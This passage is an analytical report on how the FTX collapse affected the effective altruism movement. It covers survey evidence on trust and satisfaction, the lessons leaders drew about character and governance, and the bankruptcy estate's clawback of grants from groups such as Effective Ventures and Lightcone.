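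Average satisfaction with the community fell slightly after the collapse. It was 7.16 out of 10 in *EA Survey 2022*, which includes people who answered before the collapse, 6.99 among those who answered afterwards, and 6.77 a year later. In the first survey, people also remembered being about half a point more satisfied before the crisis, but such memories are unreliable. People matched across the two surveys had given an average of 7.4 in late 2022 but remembered it as 6.9 a year later.

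Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy also fell between the surveys, although most respondents still trusted both. The researchers could not rule out that trust in 80,000 Hours had stayed the same.

### Why the surveys cannot isolate the silence

Neither survey included a direct question about EV's silence. The policy began within weeks of the bankruptcy, so almost everyone who learned of the fraud also experienced the lack of information that followed. No comparable group of members knew about the fraud but got a prompt explanation from their leaders.

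Between the surveys, EV also dealt with a sexual misconduct case involving a trustee, people argued over Wytham Abbey, and in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive. In the follow-up survey, 304 people gave reasons for being dissatisfied: 13% named FTX as a very important reason, 20% named leadership, and 22% named the way EA chooses its causes. Some of those who mentioned scandals complained about poor communication or accountability as well as the events themselves. These complaints are the most direct evidence that the handling of the crisis did additional harm, but the researchers did not count them separately.

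Trust also did not closely track which organizations the policy covered. CEA and 80,000 Hours were both bound by it, yet respondents trusted CEA much less, by almost nine-tenths of a standard deviation. Open Philanthropy was not bound by it and lost trust anyway. This counts against the idea that EV's policy was the main cause of the lost trust, though not decisively, because many respondents probably did not know whom the policy covered.

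People who left the movement in disgust were less likely to answer the surveys, and the follow-up had fewer than a third as many respondents as the first. A member of the research team thought the question about a leadership vacuum was somewhat leading. EV announced the Mintz finding two days after the follow-up opened, and MacAskill did not speak until more than three months after it closed, so the follow-up can't measure whether his account helped.

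### Behavior and public reputation

Members' behavior changed more than their average satisfaction suggests. In the follow-up survey, 31% said they had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA. Compared with a year earlier, 39% said they were less engaged and 29% said they were more engaged.

West and Richter (2023), in *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, compiled survey results for CEA and concluded that the crash had not changed overall attitudes very much within EA, among students, or among the general public, though it had affected trust in leaders. One reader of the post was glad that outsiders seemed largely unaware of the affair but shocked by how many members had lost trust.

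AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, thought this reading was too optimistic and looked at what donors did. EA Funds normally had about 36% more donors in December than in November, but in 2022 the increase was only 6%. The number of donors was about 10% lower at the start of 2023 than a year earlier, and about 20% lower by September. Falling prices for cryptocurrency and technology shares may explain part of the drop. Like the surveys, these figures cannot separate the effect of the fraud from the effect of the silence.

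The newest evidence is more encouraging. In research from February to April 2025, Rethink Priorities found that people who knew of EA viewed it largely positively, as they had the year before. Robinson and Howie reported this in early 2026 and said that EA's public image seemed at least to have stabilized, though they did not claim that CEA deserved the main credit. They also thought morale within the movement was much higher than in 2023 and 2024, but their evidence was mainly anecdotal, and CEA has an interest in good news about the movement it promotes. Engagement with CEA's programs grew by 20–25% in 2025 after declining in the previous two years.

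CEA was still having trouble hiring communications staff, partly because candidates worried about EA's damaged reputation. One applicant for another job at CEA said she had avoided any role that would put EA on her résumé. She changed her mind after reading an April Fools' post by a CEA executive that made fun of people who hide their connection to the movement.

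## What leading figures said they had learned

While EV still restricted what its people could say about its dealings with FTX, some of the movement's leaders published what they had learned. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote the longest list in 2023, with 22 ways he had changed his mind and about a dozen views he had not changed. MacAskill published his lessons in April 2024, alongside his account of the early warnings. Karnofsky, Toby Ord and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote shorter reflections.

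### How far to trust other members

Before the collapse, Todd had acted as if people in EA were more trustworthy than average. He still thought the typical member probably was. But he now believed that the movement also attracts a minority of ambitious people who are reckless, deceptive or self-deluded, and that it should assume they make up more than 1% of members. Since nobody can reliably tell who they are, he wanted to cooperate by default but still check people, especially those in influential positions.

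He also lowered his opinion of members' competence and judgment of character. He had taken Bankman-Fried's wealth as a sign of ability, and he had wanted EA to be "winning". He now advised scrutinizing more closely anyone on your own side who seems to be doing unusually well, and warned against assuming that decent colleagues will restrain a strong-willed person.

MacAskill came to a similar view, which he described as opposing "EA exceptionalism". Unless he had evidence otherwise, he would assume that members are about average for their demographic group in anything unrelated to EA, including how likely they are to commit crimes. Before he began advising the Future Fund, he had asked a successful crypto investor outside the movement about Bankman-Fried, and the investor replied, "He is a god." MacAskill thought he had been too quick to trust people who seemed to be on EA's team, and he expected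 that improving would take him a long time.

In November 2022, William MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that if the people involved had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned" the principles of effective altruism. He did not retract this in 2024, but by then he was also asking why he had treated belonging to the movement as evidence of honesty.

Todd and MacAskill's views imply different safeguards. If members are average, ordinary controls should be enough. If most are better than average but a few are much worse, organizations need unusually strict checks on their most powerful people. FTX fits Todd's view somewhat better, though one case is weak evidence of how large the dangerous minority is.

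Karnofsky's main regret was not taking more responsibility. In a March 2023 follow-up to *My takes on the FTX situation will mostly be cold, not hot*, he wrote that he had some concerns about Bankman-Fried but thought of them as someone else's problem, because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with him or FTX. He wished he had noticed how closely people were coming to associate Bankman-Fried with EA, and had tried to work out whether the movement should distance itself from him. This lesson fits the record of early warnings well.

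### Governance and character

MacAskill thought that pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a little, but that knowing how badly he ran FTX would have helped much more. The company had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer.

MacAskill had come to think that reputation is a poor guide to who will commit fraud. He cited Eugene Soltes's book *Why They Do It*, which found that white-collar criminals often had good reputations before their crimes. Some people had misgivings about Bankman-Fried, but MacAskill had not heard any about the three colleagues who joined in the fraud. Everyone he spoke to described one of them, Nishad Singh, as kind, thoughtful and honest. MacAskill concluded that people should look at the incentives and oversight a person works under, and expect more fraud in poorly regulated industries. He said he had this in mind when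 thinking about how AI companies might behave.

A commenter asked whether MacAskill or anyone at the FTX Foundation had tried in late 2021 to find out if FTX had a proper board. MacAskill did not answer in the thread. A lesson about governance helps only if someone asks about a donor's governance and is prepared to turn down money because of the answer. Todd suggested that EA organizations might refuse donations from organizations without sufficient governance. That rule would have excluded FTX, but EV's later donor checks, as Robinson described them, did not include it.

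In *Reflecting on the Last Year*, the opening talk at an EA conference, Ord (2023) put much more weight on character. He suggested thinking of it as a multiplier on a person's impact, typically 1 but ranging from perhaps −5 to +5. Character varies far less than the cost-effectiveness of charities, where the best can be hundreds of times better than typical ones, but a negative multiplier turns good into harm, and larger plans then do more damage. A project that would do 1,000 units of good under a typical leader would do 2,000 units of harm under someone with a multiplier of −2. Ord advised members not to vouch for people of flawed character or join their projects, and to be careful even when they only had doubts about someone.

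One critic replied that societies do not prevent crime just by encouraging good character, and that evidence of Bankman-Fried's bad character had not stopped him. Ord chose to talk about character because others had neglected it and everyone in the movement could work on it, though he did not think it was the most important thing to improve. Another reader wondered why he had not used such a prominent talk to discuss the more important improvements.

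Todd thought character was more important, and harder to assess, than he had believed. He wanted to avoid plans that depend on unusually virtuous people, and to treat small dishonesty as a sign of worse to come. He would probably refuse to work with anyone who had a clear record of serious dishonesty.

Governance is a more usable test than character in a case like this one. A charity could have found out that Bankman-Fried had no chief financial officer by asking, but to judge his character it would have had to decide whom to believe about the 2018 walkout.

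### Moral limits and aggressive optimizers

Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is whichever one produces the most well-being overall. Hubinger described himself as about as hardcore a utilitarian as it is possible to be. On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, he argued in *We must be very clear* (posted as evhub, 2022) that fraud for the sake of EA is unacceptable even by utilitarian standards.

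He argued first that people run on "corrupted hardware". They are very good at persuading themselves that everyone would benefit if they took money or power, so anyone who comes to believe that a particular fraud would do good should distrust that belief. He also argued that a credible promise never to commit fraud makes a person much easier to cooperate with. Such a promise would be worth little if people reconsidered it whenever the stakes were high enough.

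A commenter objected that these advantages cannot be infinite, and that a few billion dollars is a lot of money. Another replied that they don't need to be infinite, because the choice is whether to adopt the rule for every situation one might face, and people can very rarely be certain of getting away with fraud. A third said that condemning FTX was easy once it had no more money to give, and that the real test would come if Bankman-Fried made a few billion dollars some other way and offered it to EA.

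Ord reached much the same conclusion from the history of philosophy. He said utilitarians have distinguished for more than 200 years between a standard for judging outcomes and a method for making everyday decisions. Following common-sense rules usually produces better outcomes than calculating case by case, and Ord thought Bankman-Fried had probably dismissed this point as soft. He also argued against maximizing, because pushing a single measure to its limit sacrifices whatever it leaves out. Going from 99% to 100% of one good can mean giving up a great deal of the others.

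MacAskill added that utilitarianism is only one plausible moral view and that nobody should be at all confident in it. He regretted treating moral limits as an afterthought when explaining EA.

Todd worried more about temperament than doctrine. He used "aggressive optimizing" to mean being overconfident in one's own view and willing to act on it ambitiously, even if this breaks important norms. A radical worldview can encourage people with this temperament or help them rationalize what they do, and he thought this was as true of radical socialism or deep ecology as of some kinds of EA. He was not sure that ordinary members needed to become more moderate, but he wanted the culture to deter the most extreme people, including "gung-ho" utilitarians.

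Hubinger's post is a reason not to screen people by their philosophy. He held the suspect doctrine yet condemned the fraud almost at once, and a dishonest person could easily claim to hold moderate views. Todd's advice to check whether someone has broken norms before is a better way to screen. Karnofsky wanted to debate the doctrine on its merits, because he thought nobody could change what EA's members value just by telling them to.

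Todd did not blame the movement's usual attitude to risk. Bankman-Fried's stated views were extreme even within EA, and the fraud was probably a bad bet by his own standards, since it was likely to come out and do enormous damage. Todd became more skeptical of encouraging people to earn billions to give away, though not of software engineers donating part of their salaries. He also became warier of plans that rely on well-placed people making the right decision at a crucial moment, for example in a political party or an AI lab.

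MacAskill compared EA's situation after the collapse to driving in a 30 mph zone where nearly everyone does 35. He said EA members could once drive like everyone else, but should now keep to 30 because outsiders distrust them. Jonas V, who in 2021 had put the risk of FTX losing customers' money at 10%, thought this missed the main problem, which was that Bankman-Fried was doing 60 and the members who saw it did not stop him. MacAskill's advice may help to repair the movement's reputation, but Jonas V's point is more relevant to preventing another fraud, because following the rules more carefully does not stop someone else from breaking them.

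### Whether EA contributed to the fraud

Denis, the commenter who had defended the lawyers' advice on public relations, wanted EA to present itself as one of Bankman-Fried's victims. Ryan Carey, another forum member, disagreed. In the discussion under MacAskill's post, he repeated an argument he had first made in September 2023, that EA had contributed to the fraud in four ways:

- *People.* Bankman-Fried was the best-known member of EA, and members held most of the senior posts at FTX and its foundation.
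- *Resources.* EA members invested in the business and worked for it.
- *Reputation.* Bankman-Fried's philosophy of giving and his supposed frugality made him look more ethical than he was.
- *Ideology.* He professed what Carey regarded as an extreme variant of EA, and had argued years earlier on Felicifia, a utilitarian web forum, that stealing was not wrong in principle.

Carey accepted that the people and money involved could be consistent with EA having been a victim, so he put most weight on ideology. He also asked why EA members, about a millionth of the world's population, had committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history.

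The comparison rests on a single case, which makes it less striking. Any small group with one member on a short list of enormous frauds would have a similarly high ratio, and Carey chose the group after the fraud. He mentioned several other crypto crimes in and around the community, which would be better evidence, but did not compare their frequency with the rate among other people in crypto.

Todd and Ord pointed out that Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian before he discovered EA. Todd attributed the fraud mainly to personality, weak governance and ordinary human failings, and thought the ideas got critics' attention because they were more interesting. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* that EA's members were exaggerating their own part in the affair.

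Carey and Denis are partly answering different questions. Carey is right that EA helped cause what happened, since it supplied Alameda's first investors and employees. Denis is right that nobody has shown that anyone in EA outside Bankman-Fried's inner circle knew about the crime. The role of ideology is the hardest to establish, because a founder has an obvious motive to take customers' deposits if it might save his company, whatever his philosophy.

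### Who should run the movement, and under what name

MacAskill's positions at EV and the Future Fund made it very hard for him to defend the movement after the collapse or help it understand what had happened. He wished he had started building a larger board for EV, and moved off it himself, as early as 2017 or 2018. One of the biggest lessons he drew was to decentralize, with clearer separation between people's roles and between organizations.

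In the same comment, however, he wrote that he now leaned toward thinking someone should "own" managing the movement, and that it should be CEA. Some work benefits everyone, but no other organization has enough reason to do it. He also said that EA should not have a leader. These views are compatible if CEA handles certain shared tasks without speaking for members or controlling other charities. But MacAskill did not say which tasks he meant, or whether they would include investigating a questionable donor.

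Rob Bensinger, who had asked why there was no postmortem, agreed that CEA should take charge. If it would not, he wanted it to change its name. He thought ambiguity was the worst option, because members wait for the apparent leader to act while that leader can say it never accepted the job. Todd was unsure whether EA should become more or less centralized. He liked the idea of making particular people responsible for coordination, but also wanted a looser collection of organizations and brands.

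Karnofsky, Todd and MacAskill disagreed about the EA name. Karnofsky thought it was a poor brand for reaching the wider public, because it combined very different causes under a label that sounded self-righteous and "punchable". He would keep the name for people who want to spend a lot of time working out how to do the most good, and otherwise build networks around causes such as AI risk or animal welfare. Todd suggested that 80,000 Hours should develop more of its own identity. He was also less keen on EA as a way of life, with friends, housing and income all depending on the movement, because this makes it harder to criticize other members. MacAskill argued that EA needed people who were willing to defend it by name, because so many others wanted to distance themselves from it.

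Todd was drawn to both positions. He thought being publicly associated with EA was now worth less, but he hoped others would stay and improve the movement while its culture was unusually easy to change. Either choice may be reasonable for an individual, but if the people with the best alternatives leave, reform becomes harder for those who stay.

Todd and Karnofsky also considered community building less valuable than before. Todd thought it plausible that at least half of the efforts funded in 2022 should not be funded again. Severin, who coordinated the EA group in Berlin, objected that if grants became harder to get, organizers would have even more reason to chase growth and neglect accountability. Severin was raising money for that post at the time and disclosed the conflict of interest.

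### The case for learning little

Scott Alexander, a writer in the movement, thought people were learning too much from the collapse. In *Against learning from dramatic events* (2024), he argued that they should estimate in advance how often disasters happen, prepare accordingly, and hardly change their minds when disasters occur about as often as expected.

He compared FTX with the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023. After FTX, people told EA to call out a deceptive chief executive before it had full proof, to insist on strong boards, and to say nothing in a scandal until a good lawyer approved. After OpenAI, they told it not to accuse a chief executive without proof, not to let boards cause disruption, and to give its side of the story immediately. He argued that someone who learns as much as possible from each disaster will swing from one mistake to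 the opposite one.

FTX needed a working board, and OpenAI's board needed to prepare its case better. A company could learn from both, so the two sets of lessons are less contradictory than Alexander suggests. But members of EA had already made the kind of mistake he describes. FTX's apparent success had moved Todd toward a faster and more chaotic style of management, and he later thought he had probably been wrong to change his mind because of one example. That apparent success had also helped make Karnofsky less cautious about grants.

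An invented example shows how much a single fraud should change a charity's estimate of the risk that a donor will commit fraud. Suppose the charity gives 80% weight to the hypothesis that each major donor has a 2% chance of committing a large fraud, and 20% weight to the hypothesis that the chance is 10%. Its overall estimate for any one donor is therefore 3.6%. Then one of its two major donors turns out to be a fraud.

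| | If the chance is 2% | If the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the fraud | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of exactly one fraud among two donors | 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92% | 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% |
| Weight times probability | 3.14% | 3.60% |
| Weight after the fraud | 47% | 53% |

The charity now thinks the higher figure is slightly more likely than not, and its estimate for the next donor rises from 3.6% to about 6.3%.

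This is a reasonable change for a charity that knew little about how often rich donors commit fraud, if the next donor resembles the previous ones. A charity that had studied hundreds of similar donors would barely change its estimate after one more case. One that already gave the 10% hypothesis a weight of 95% would raise its estimate only from 9.6% to 9.9%, because it had already accounted for the possibility.

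Even a large change in the estimate may not affect what the charity should do. Suppose that a fraud would cost it $30 million and that a thorough check would prevent a tenth of such losses. The check is worth about $108,000 per donor before the fraud and $188,000 after it. If it costs $50,000, the charity should have been doing it all along. The fraud changes the right decision only if the check costs between $108,000 and $188,000. One commenter under *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* argued similarly that EA should have expected fraud in unregulated finance, but still wanted new guidelines for dealing with it.

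Alexander allows, among other exceptions, that people should change their minds more if an event exposes a deeper flaw in their thinking or shows them how someone close to them really behaves. FTX did both. EA's leaders had known Bankman-Fried for years and had heard complaints about him. EV's shared legal liability and weak conflict-of-interest procedures were also problems regardless of how common fraud is. Alexander's argument is therefore a strong objection to confident claims about how many dangerous people EA attracts, but a weak one to lessons about how its organizations handled warnings and money.

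He also thinks disasters help people coordinate, even when they reveal little new information. For example, EV's boards made most of their reforms only after the collapse.

### Experience or shared values

Robinson concluded from his time at EV that EA organizations undervalue professional experience compared with intelligence and commitment to the cause. He thought the balance should vary by job. A researcher who compares causes needs to share the organization's values, an accountant mainly needs to know accounting, and a lawyer falls somewhere in between. He recommended an in-house lawyer who understands the mission and can question the advice of more specialized outside lawyers.

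Ben West, the former Alameda employee, had shared this view until he listed EV's major problems in a spreadsheet and found mixed results for outside experts. At least from the problems he knew about, he did not think EV's history supported a shift toward experience. He saw a parallel in technology startups, where inexperienced founders often outperform the experienced managers they hire. He did warn against confusing people who sincerely try to do their job well with people who only say they care about the mission.

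Robinson replied that their views might be compatible, because he wanted organizations that had gone to the other extreme to give somewhat more weight to experience. West's count cannot settle the disagreement. A reader asked him for a public version or some examples, since other people could not judge which problems he had included or what counted as doing better. Robinson also described failures by experts. He said EV's outside lawyers varied a great deal in quality, and he thought EV should have spent more time vetting them.

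EV's search for a new American chief executive shows how hard Robinson's advice was to follow. After a long process, EV found no one with both the necessary operational experience and Robinson's understanding of EA, so he kept the post while running CEA. He acknowledged that separate chief executives would have been better, partly because of the potential conflict of interest.

### Which lessons reached a rule, a budget or a job

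Readers soon noticed that the reflections contained few commitments. In the discussion of *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX*, a member who had been stepping back from EA asked leaders to say what they would do. The table pairs each main lesson with the closest practical change, although in several cases the organization was already making the change or had other reasons for it.

| Lesson | Who drew it | Closest practical change |
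|---|---|---|
| Verify people's trustworthiness | Todd, MacAskill | EV's new rules on donors, conflicts of interest and choosing trustees |
| Keep roles separate | MacAskill | He left EV's board and planned to stay off boards for a while |
| Value community building less | Todd, Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy took this into account when ranking grants in early 2023 |
| Give someone charge of the movement | MacAskill | CEA took over EA Funds in 2025 |
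| Rely less on the EA name | Todd, Karnofsky | 80,000 Hours moved toward a single cause; CEA did not |
| Identify and warn about bad actors | Karnofsky | No organization appears to have taken on checking donors for the whole movement |

Karnofsky did not expect his greater caution to make a dramatic visible difference to Open Philanthropy's grants. He had changed his mind only moderately and still favored moving faster than he had about five years earlier.

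80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would focus on helping people work toward a good transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. This resembles Todd's suggestion that it build its own identity and direct people toward particular causes. But its main reason was that such AI might arrive soon, so the change is only weak evidence that it was acting on a lesson from FTX.

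CEA, by contrast, decided in 2024 to keep building a movement around EA's general principles instead of one cause, and by early 2026 it was reporting renewed growth. MacAskill's call to stand up for EA by name therefore had more influence there than Todd and Karnofsky's doubts, as might be expected at an organization whose purpose is to build the EA community.

Karnofsky's wish for better warnings about bad actors has produced the fewest visible results. Jonas V had taken some concerns to CEA's community health team before the collapse and found it short of resources. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, doubted that the team had been equipped to judge whether someone was running a business responsibly. Carey had assumed that the team was responsible for spotting such dangers. He complained in 2024 that since the collapse the team had expanded its work to include "epistemic health", meaning how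 well the community reasons, instead of concentrating on catastrophic risks to the movement.

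## AI safety grants lost and reclaimed

Many AI safety groups lost grants that FTX had promised them, and the company's bankruptcy estate could demand back money they had already received and often spent.

### What the Future Fund gave and promised

The Future Fund aimed to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it might give as much as $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. It passed $100 million within about four months of opening. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million and expected to make roughly $25 million more soon.

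They listed 76 of the grants, worth about $20 million, under artificial intelligence. AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money, less than EA ($34 million) or pandemics and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million). The AI figure probably understates the fund's support for AI safety, because some grants for building the EA community also supported people who worked on AI.

The fund chose its grants in three ways.

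| Method | All causes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 grants, $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 grants, $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
| Chosen by the fund's staff | 25 grants, $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million |

In the regranting program, more than 100 people outside the fund each had a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars and chose which grants to make. The fund's staff checked each choice mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. Nearly four-fifths of the AI grants came through this program. The open call lasted three weeks and attracted more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted about 4% of them.

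Most of the money went to a few large recipients. Across all causes, 41 grants of at least $500,000 made up $109 million of the total, while 119 grants of less than $50,000 came to about $2 million. Losing one of the small grants could cost a researcher most of a year's income, but another funder could have replaced all of them fairly cheaply.

The June totals do not separate money the fund had sent from money it had only promised, and nobody appears to have published a full list of the unpaid grants. Some EV projects lost funding, as did individuals such as Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who explained why people were keeping quiet. TIME's later figure of more than $160 million is close to the June total plus the $25 million then on its way. If AI's share stayed the same, the fund had given or promised about $24 million to AI work by the autumn.

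The promised grants disappeared all at once because the fund relied on new money from Bankman-Fried and his companies. A commenter under *Process for returning FTX funds announced* inferred from public statements that FTX's charitable arm had no assets of its own. A foundation with a separate endowment might have kept paying for a while, although the estate would probably have tried to recover the endowment too.

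### How a charity can owe back a gift it has spent

A bankruptcy estate can reverse some of the payments a company made before it failed. Without this power, the people running a failing business could pay their friends and leave everyone else with nothing. American law gives the estate two main grounds for a clawback.

The first is a *preferential transfer*, a payment on an existing debt that gives one creditor more than it would have received in the bankruptcy. The payment must have been made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, or in the year before if the recipient was an insider. The rule mostly affects suppliers and lenders. A gift does not usually pay off a debt, so most of FTX's grantees were at less risk from this rule.

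The second is a *fraudulent transfer*. Despite the name, the recipient need not have done anything wrong. The estate can win by proving that the company made the payment to cheat its creditors or keep money out of their reach. It can also win without proving intent if the company was insolvent and did not receive reasonably equivalent value in return. A donor receives no such value, so when the payment was a gift, a claim that doesn't rely on intent depends mainly on whether the company was solvent.

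The estate can claim a payment only if it was made within the *look-back period*. For fraudulent transfers, federal law sets this period at two years before the bankruptcy filing, but the estate can also use state laws, which usually go back four years. FTX filed less than nine months after the Future Fund opened, so every grant the fund had paid fell within even the two-year period.

A recipient that acted in good faith has a defense, but only to the extent that it gave the company something of value. Suppose FTX paid a shop $50,000 for computers and gave a charity $50,000 for AI safety research, and neither recipient suspected anything wrong. The shop can keep the money because FTX got the computers. The charity may have done excellent research, but FTX and its creditors got nothing from it that they could sell.

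The estate can claim the value of a gift even if the charity has already spent the money as the donor intended. A charity that paid its researchers with a grant may therefore have to raise the same amount again from other donors, who had nothing to do with the fraud.

A 1998 US law, the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act, shields charitable gifts of up to 15% of the donor's annual income, and larger ones if they fit the donor's usual pattern of giving. But it covers only donations by individuals, and it does not apply if the donor meant to defraud creditors. It therefore gave charities little protection against claims over corporate money from FTX.

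Bankman-Fried argued that FTX always had more assets than debts. The appeals judges thought this irrelevant to his crimes, but it could have mattered in some of these cases. In January 2024 the estate told the court that it expected to repay customers in full, which some lawyers thought would weaken any clawback claim that did not rest on fraudulent intent. But the estate owed customers only what their holdings had been worth on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it could repay them largely because cryptocurrency prices had risen since then. Its ability to repay them in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that FTX was solvent when it made the grants.

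The estate had until November 2024 to sue, and neither a letter demanding money nor negotiations extended the deadline on their own, so both sides had a reason to settle as it approached. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large charity that manages money for other donors, reached a deal less than two weeks before the deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024). That deal and a settlement with Evolve Bank together brought the estate about $21 million.

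### Effective Ventures paid in full

Effective Ventures (EV) made the largest known repayment of any group close to the movement. In November 2023, the FTX estate asked a Delaware judge to approve a settlement with EV's American charity for more than $22.5 million (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). EV's British charity paid a further $4.2 million. In December 2023, EV announced that the total of $26,786,503 equaled what the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

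The estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter on a post by Habryka, who had noticed the court filing, thought EV probably had no workable defense for the 2022 money but a fairly good one for the older gifts. FTX's affiliates had made most of the older gifts more than four years before the bankruptcy, and it would have been harder to prove that Alameda was insolvent at the time.

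The settlement also released the American charity from having to give the estate further evidence. The commenter mentioned this as a possible motive for settling but thought it very unlikely, because the estate could still question the British charity, which probably knew most of the same things.

EV said it paid with money that came from FTX or that another donor had knowingly let it use for this purpose. It did not use other donations people had made to particular projects. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost, but EV's announcement did not name a donor.

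Most of the money in the American settlement had been for CEA and Longview Philanthropy. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented teenagers, and the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can had each received about $750,000. Little of it was for AI safety research itself. But the settlement also ended the claim's threat to EV projects that had never received anything from FTX.

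It was also good news for people who had received small grants of FTX money through EV. The estate told the court that suing many of them would cost more than it was worth, and that they might have defenses that EV did not. The law gives more protection to people who receive money second hand, provided they acted in good faith and gave something of value in return.

### The lawsuit over Lightcone's grants

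The estate had a harder time recovering money from Lightcone, which had spent nearly all its FTX money and had no rich donor ready to replace it. Lightcone was legally part of its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. On 13 May 2024 the estate sued CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation in Delaware (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). One of the Lightcone companies had never done anything and, according to Habryka, had never owned more than $50.

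The estate wanted about $5 million. Habryka replied that Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants, all in 2022, and had spent most of it on shared offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety. The other $1 million was a deposit that FTX had paid for a property purchase. He said that Lightcone had never owned the deposit and that the company that handled the sale still held it. The purchase had gone through on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and by the time the deposit was due back, nobody at FTX was answering.

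The complaint also alleged that Lightcone had ignored the estate's letters in 2023. Habryka confirmed that he had not answered some of them. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and as he remembered it, every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait, because it was unclear whether the estate could settle and because the estate would use anything he said against him. By 2024 he thought this advice had been somewhat mistaken, and that a lawyer's advice is generally a poor excuse for immoral behavior. He did not feel very guilty, though, because the stakes were high and he had no experience of such cases.

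Before the lawsuit, Habryka had offered to have Lightcone pay about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it then had. The estate rejected the offer and did not propose another figure. One reader pointed out that $700,000 was 17.5 cents per dollar of the grants, and that Lightcone's lack of money did little to justify the amount if the deal would also have released CFAR. Habryka said he could not answer without risking his legal privilege.

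The two sides settled within months. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from the end of 2024, Habryka (2024) reported that Lightcone had paid $1.7 million, by his estimate around half of what FTX had given it. Legal fees used up another 15%, which would be about $600,000 on a total of $4 million, nearly as much as the offer the estate had refused. He had also spent most of his energy in the previous year on the case.

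Lightcone paid a much smaller share of its grants than EV did, even counting legal fees, but this does not show that EV should have fought. EV had the money, a regulator watching it, and a dozen projects that wanted to raise funds and leave. The estate could also press EV for the full amount because EV, or someone behind it, could pay. The estate could collect little from Lightcone, which gave Lightcone some bargaining power but also made losing in court far more dangerous for it.

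In both cases, other donors seem to have paid at least part of the bill. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the parent organization of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which he largely finances, supplied Lightcone's $1.7 million. They treated most of it as an advance. Tallinn would pay Lightcone only half of any future SFF grant until he had withheld $1.29 million.

### Other grantees, large and small

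The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps university researchers working on threats to humanity's survival, also settled and returned FTX money. It published the outcome, and someone posted it on the EA Forum to help other recipients who might face claims.

The estate was more aggressive with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. In October 2023 it asked the court to help it get information about $6.5 million the center had received, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. That is about a third of the total the Future Fund had listed under AI by June 2022. The estate does not appear to have sued the center, and neither side seems to have announced how the matter ended.

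The FTX estate did not single out AI safety groups. Stanford University promised to return all its gifts from FTX, which the estate put at $5.5 million (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*). The estate also sued six political organizations over about $28.75 million in donations, then agreed to drop those cases in July 2025 (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*). The organizations may still have returned some of the money, since a dismissal can follow a payment.

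The estate sometimes took no interest in recovering small grants. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is by someone who had received $33,000 and still had about a fifth of it after the legal danger had passed. The author thought keeping the remainder was indefensible and tried to return it, but the estate did not reply. The author then planned to donate it to Feeding America, a network of food banks, partly because FTX had not funded that kind of work and the author would gain nothing from the gift. The author argued that large-scale philanthropy depends on an economy where people can trust each other, and that keeping stolen money for a good cause damages this trust. Another recipient gave away an entire grant, although it was too small to be worth a lawsuit.

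### Whether charities deserve more protection

Habryka thought bankruptcy law was "kind of broken" in how it treats charities, and said that several judges who had ruled against nonprofits had called on Congress to change it. He thought one improvement would be to extend the 1998 act to gifts from companies and foundations.

Another participant, who knew the law well, doubted that any modest reform would have helped Lightcone. FTX had given it the money within about seven months of its bankruptcy, so the look-back period would have had to be even shorter than that. Such a short period would encourage owners of failing companies to give everything to their favorite charities, since most people would rather fund a cause than pay their creditors. A limit based on profits would not have helped either, because FTX had reported large losses to the tax authorities. And the 1998 act would still not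 apply to a donor who set out to defraud people.

The same participant thought the charity usually had a weaker moral claim than the victims, because it had got some of the good it wanted from the donation and they had got nothing. This seems right as a general rule, though the rule is harder on the staff and donors who have to make up the loss than on the person who caused it.

The participant also suggested that charities might deserve strong protection for a large corporate gift only if the company had passed an acceptable, comprehensive audit. This would give charities a financial reason to ask for the kind of assurance that EV's background checks did not provide. Under present law, a charity that accepts a big gift from an unaudited company may have to repay it if the company fails. The charity can reduce this risk by spending the money slowly or keeping some in reserve.

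### Emergency grants and a higher bar

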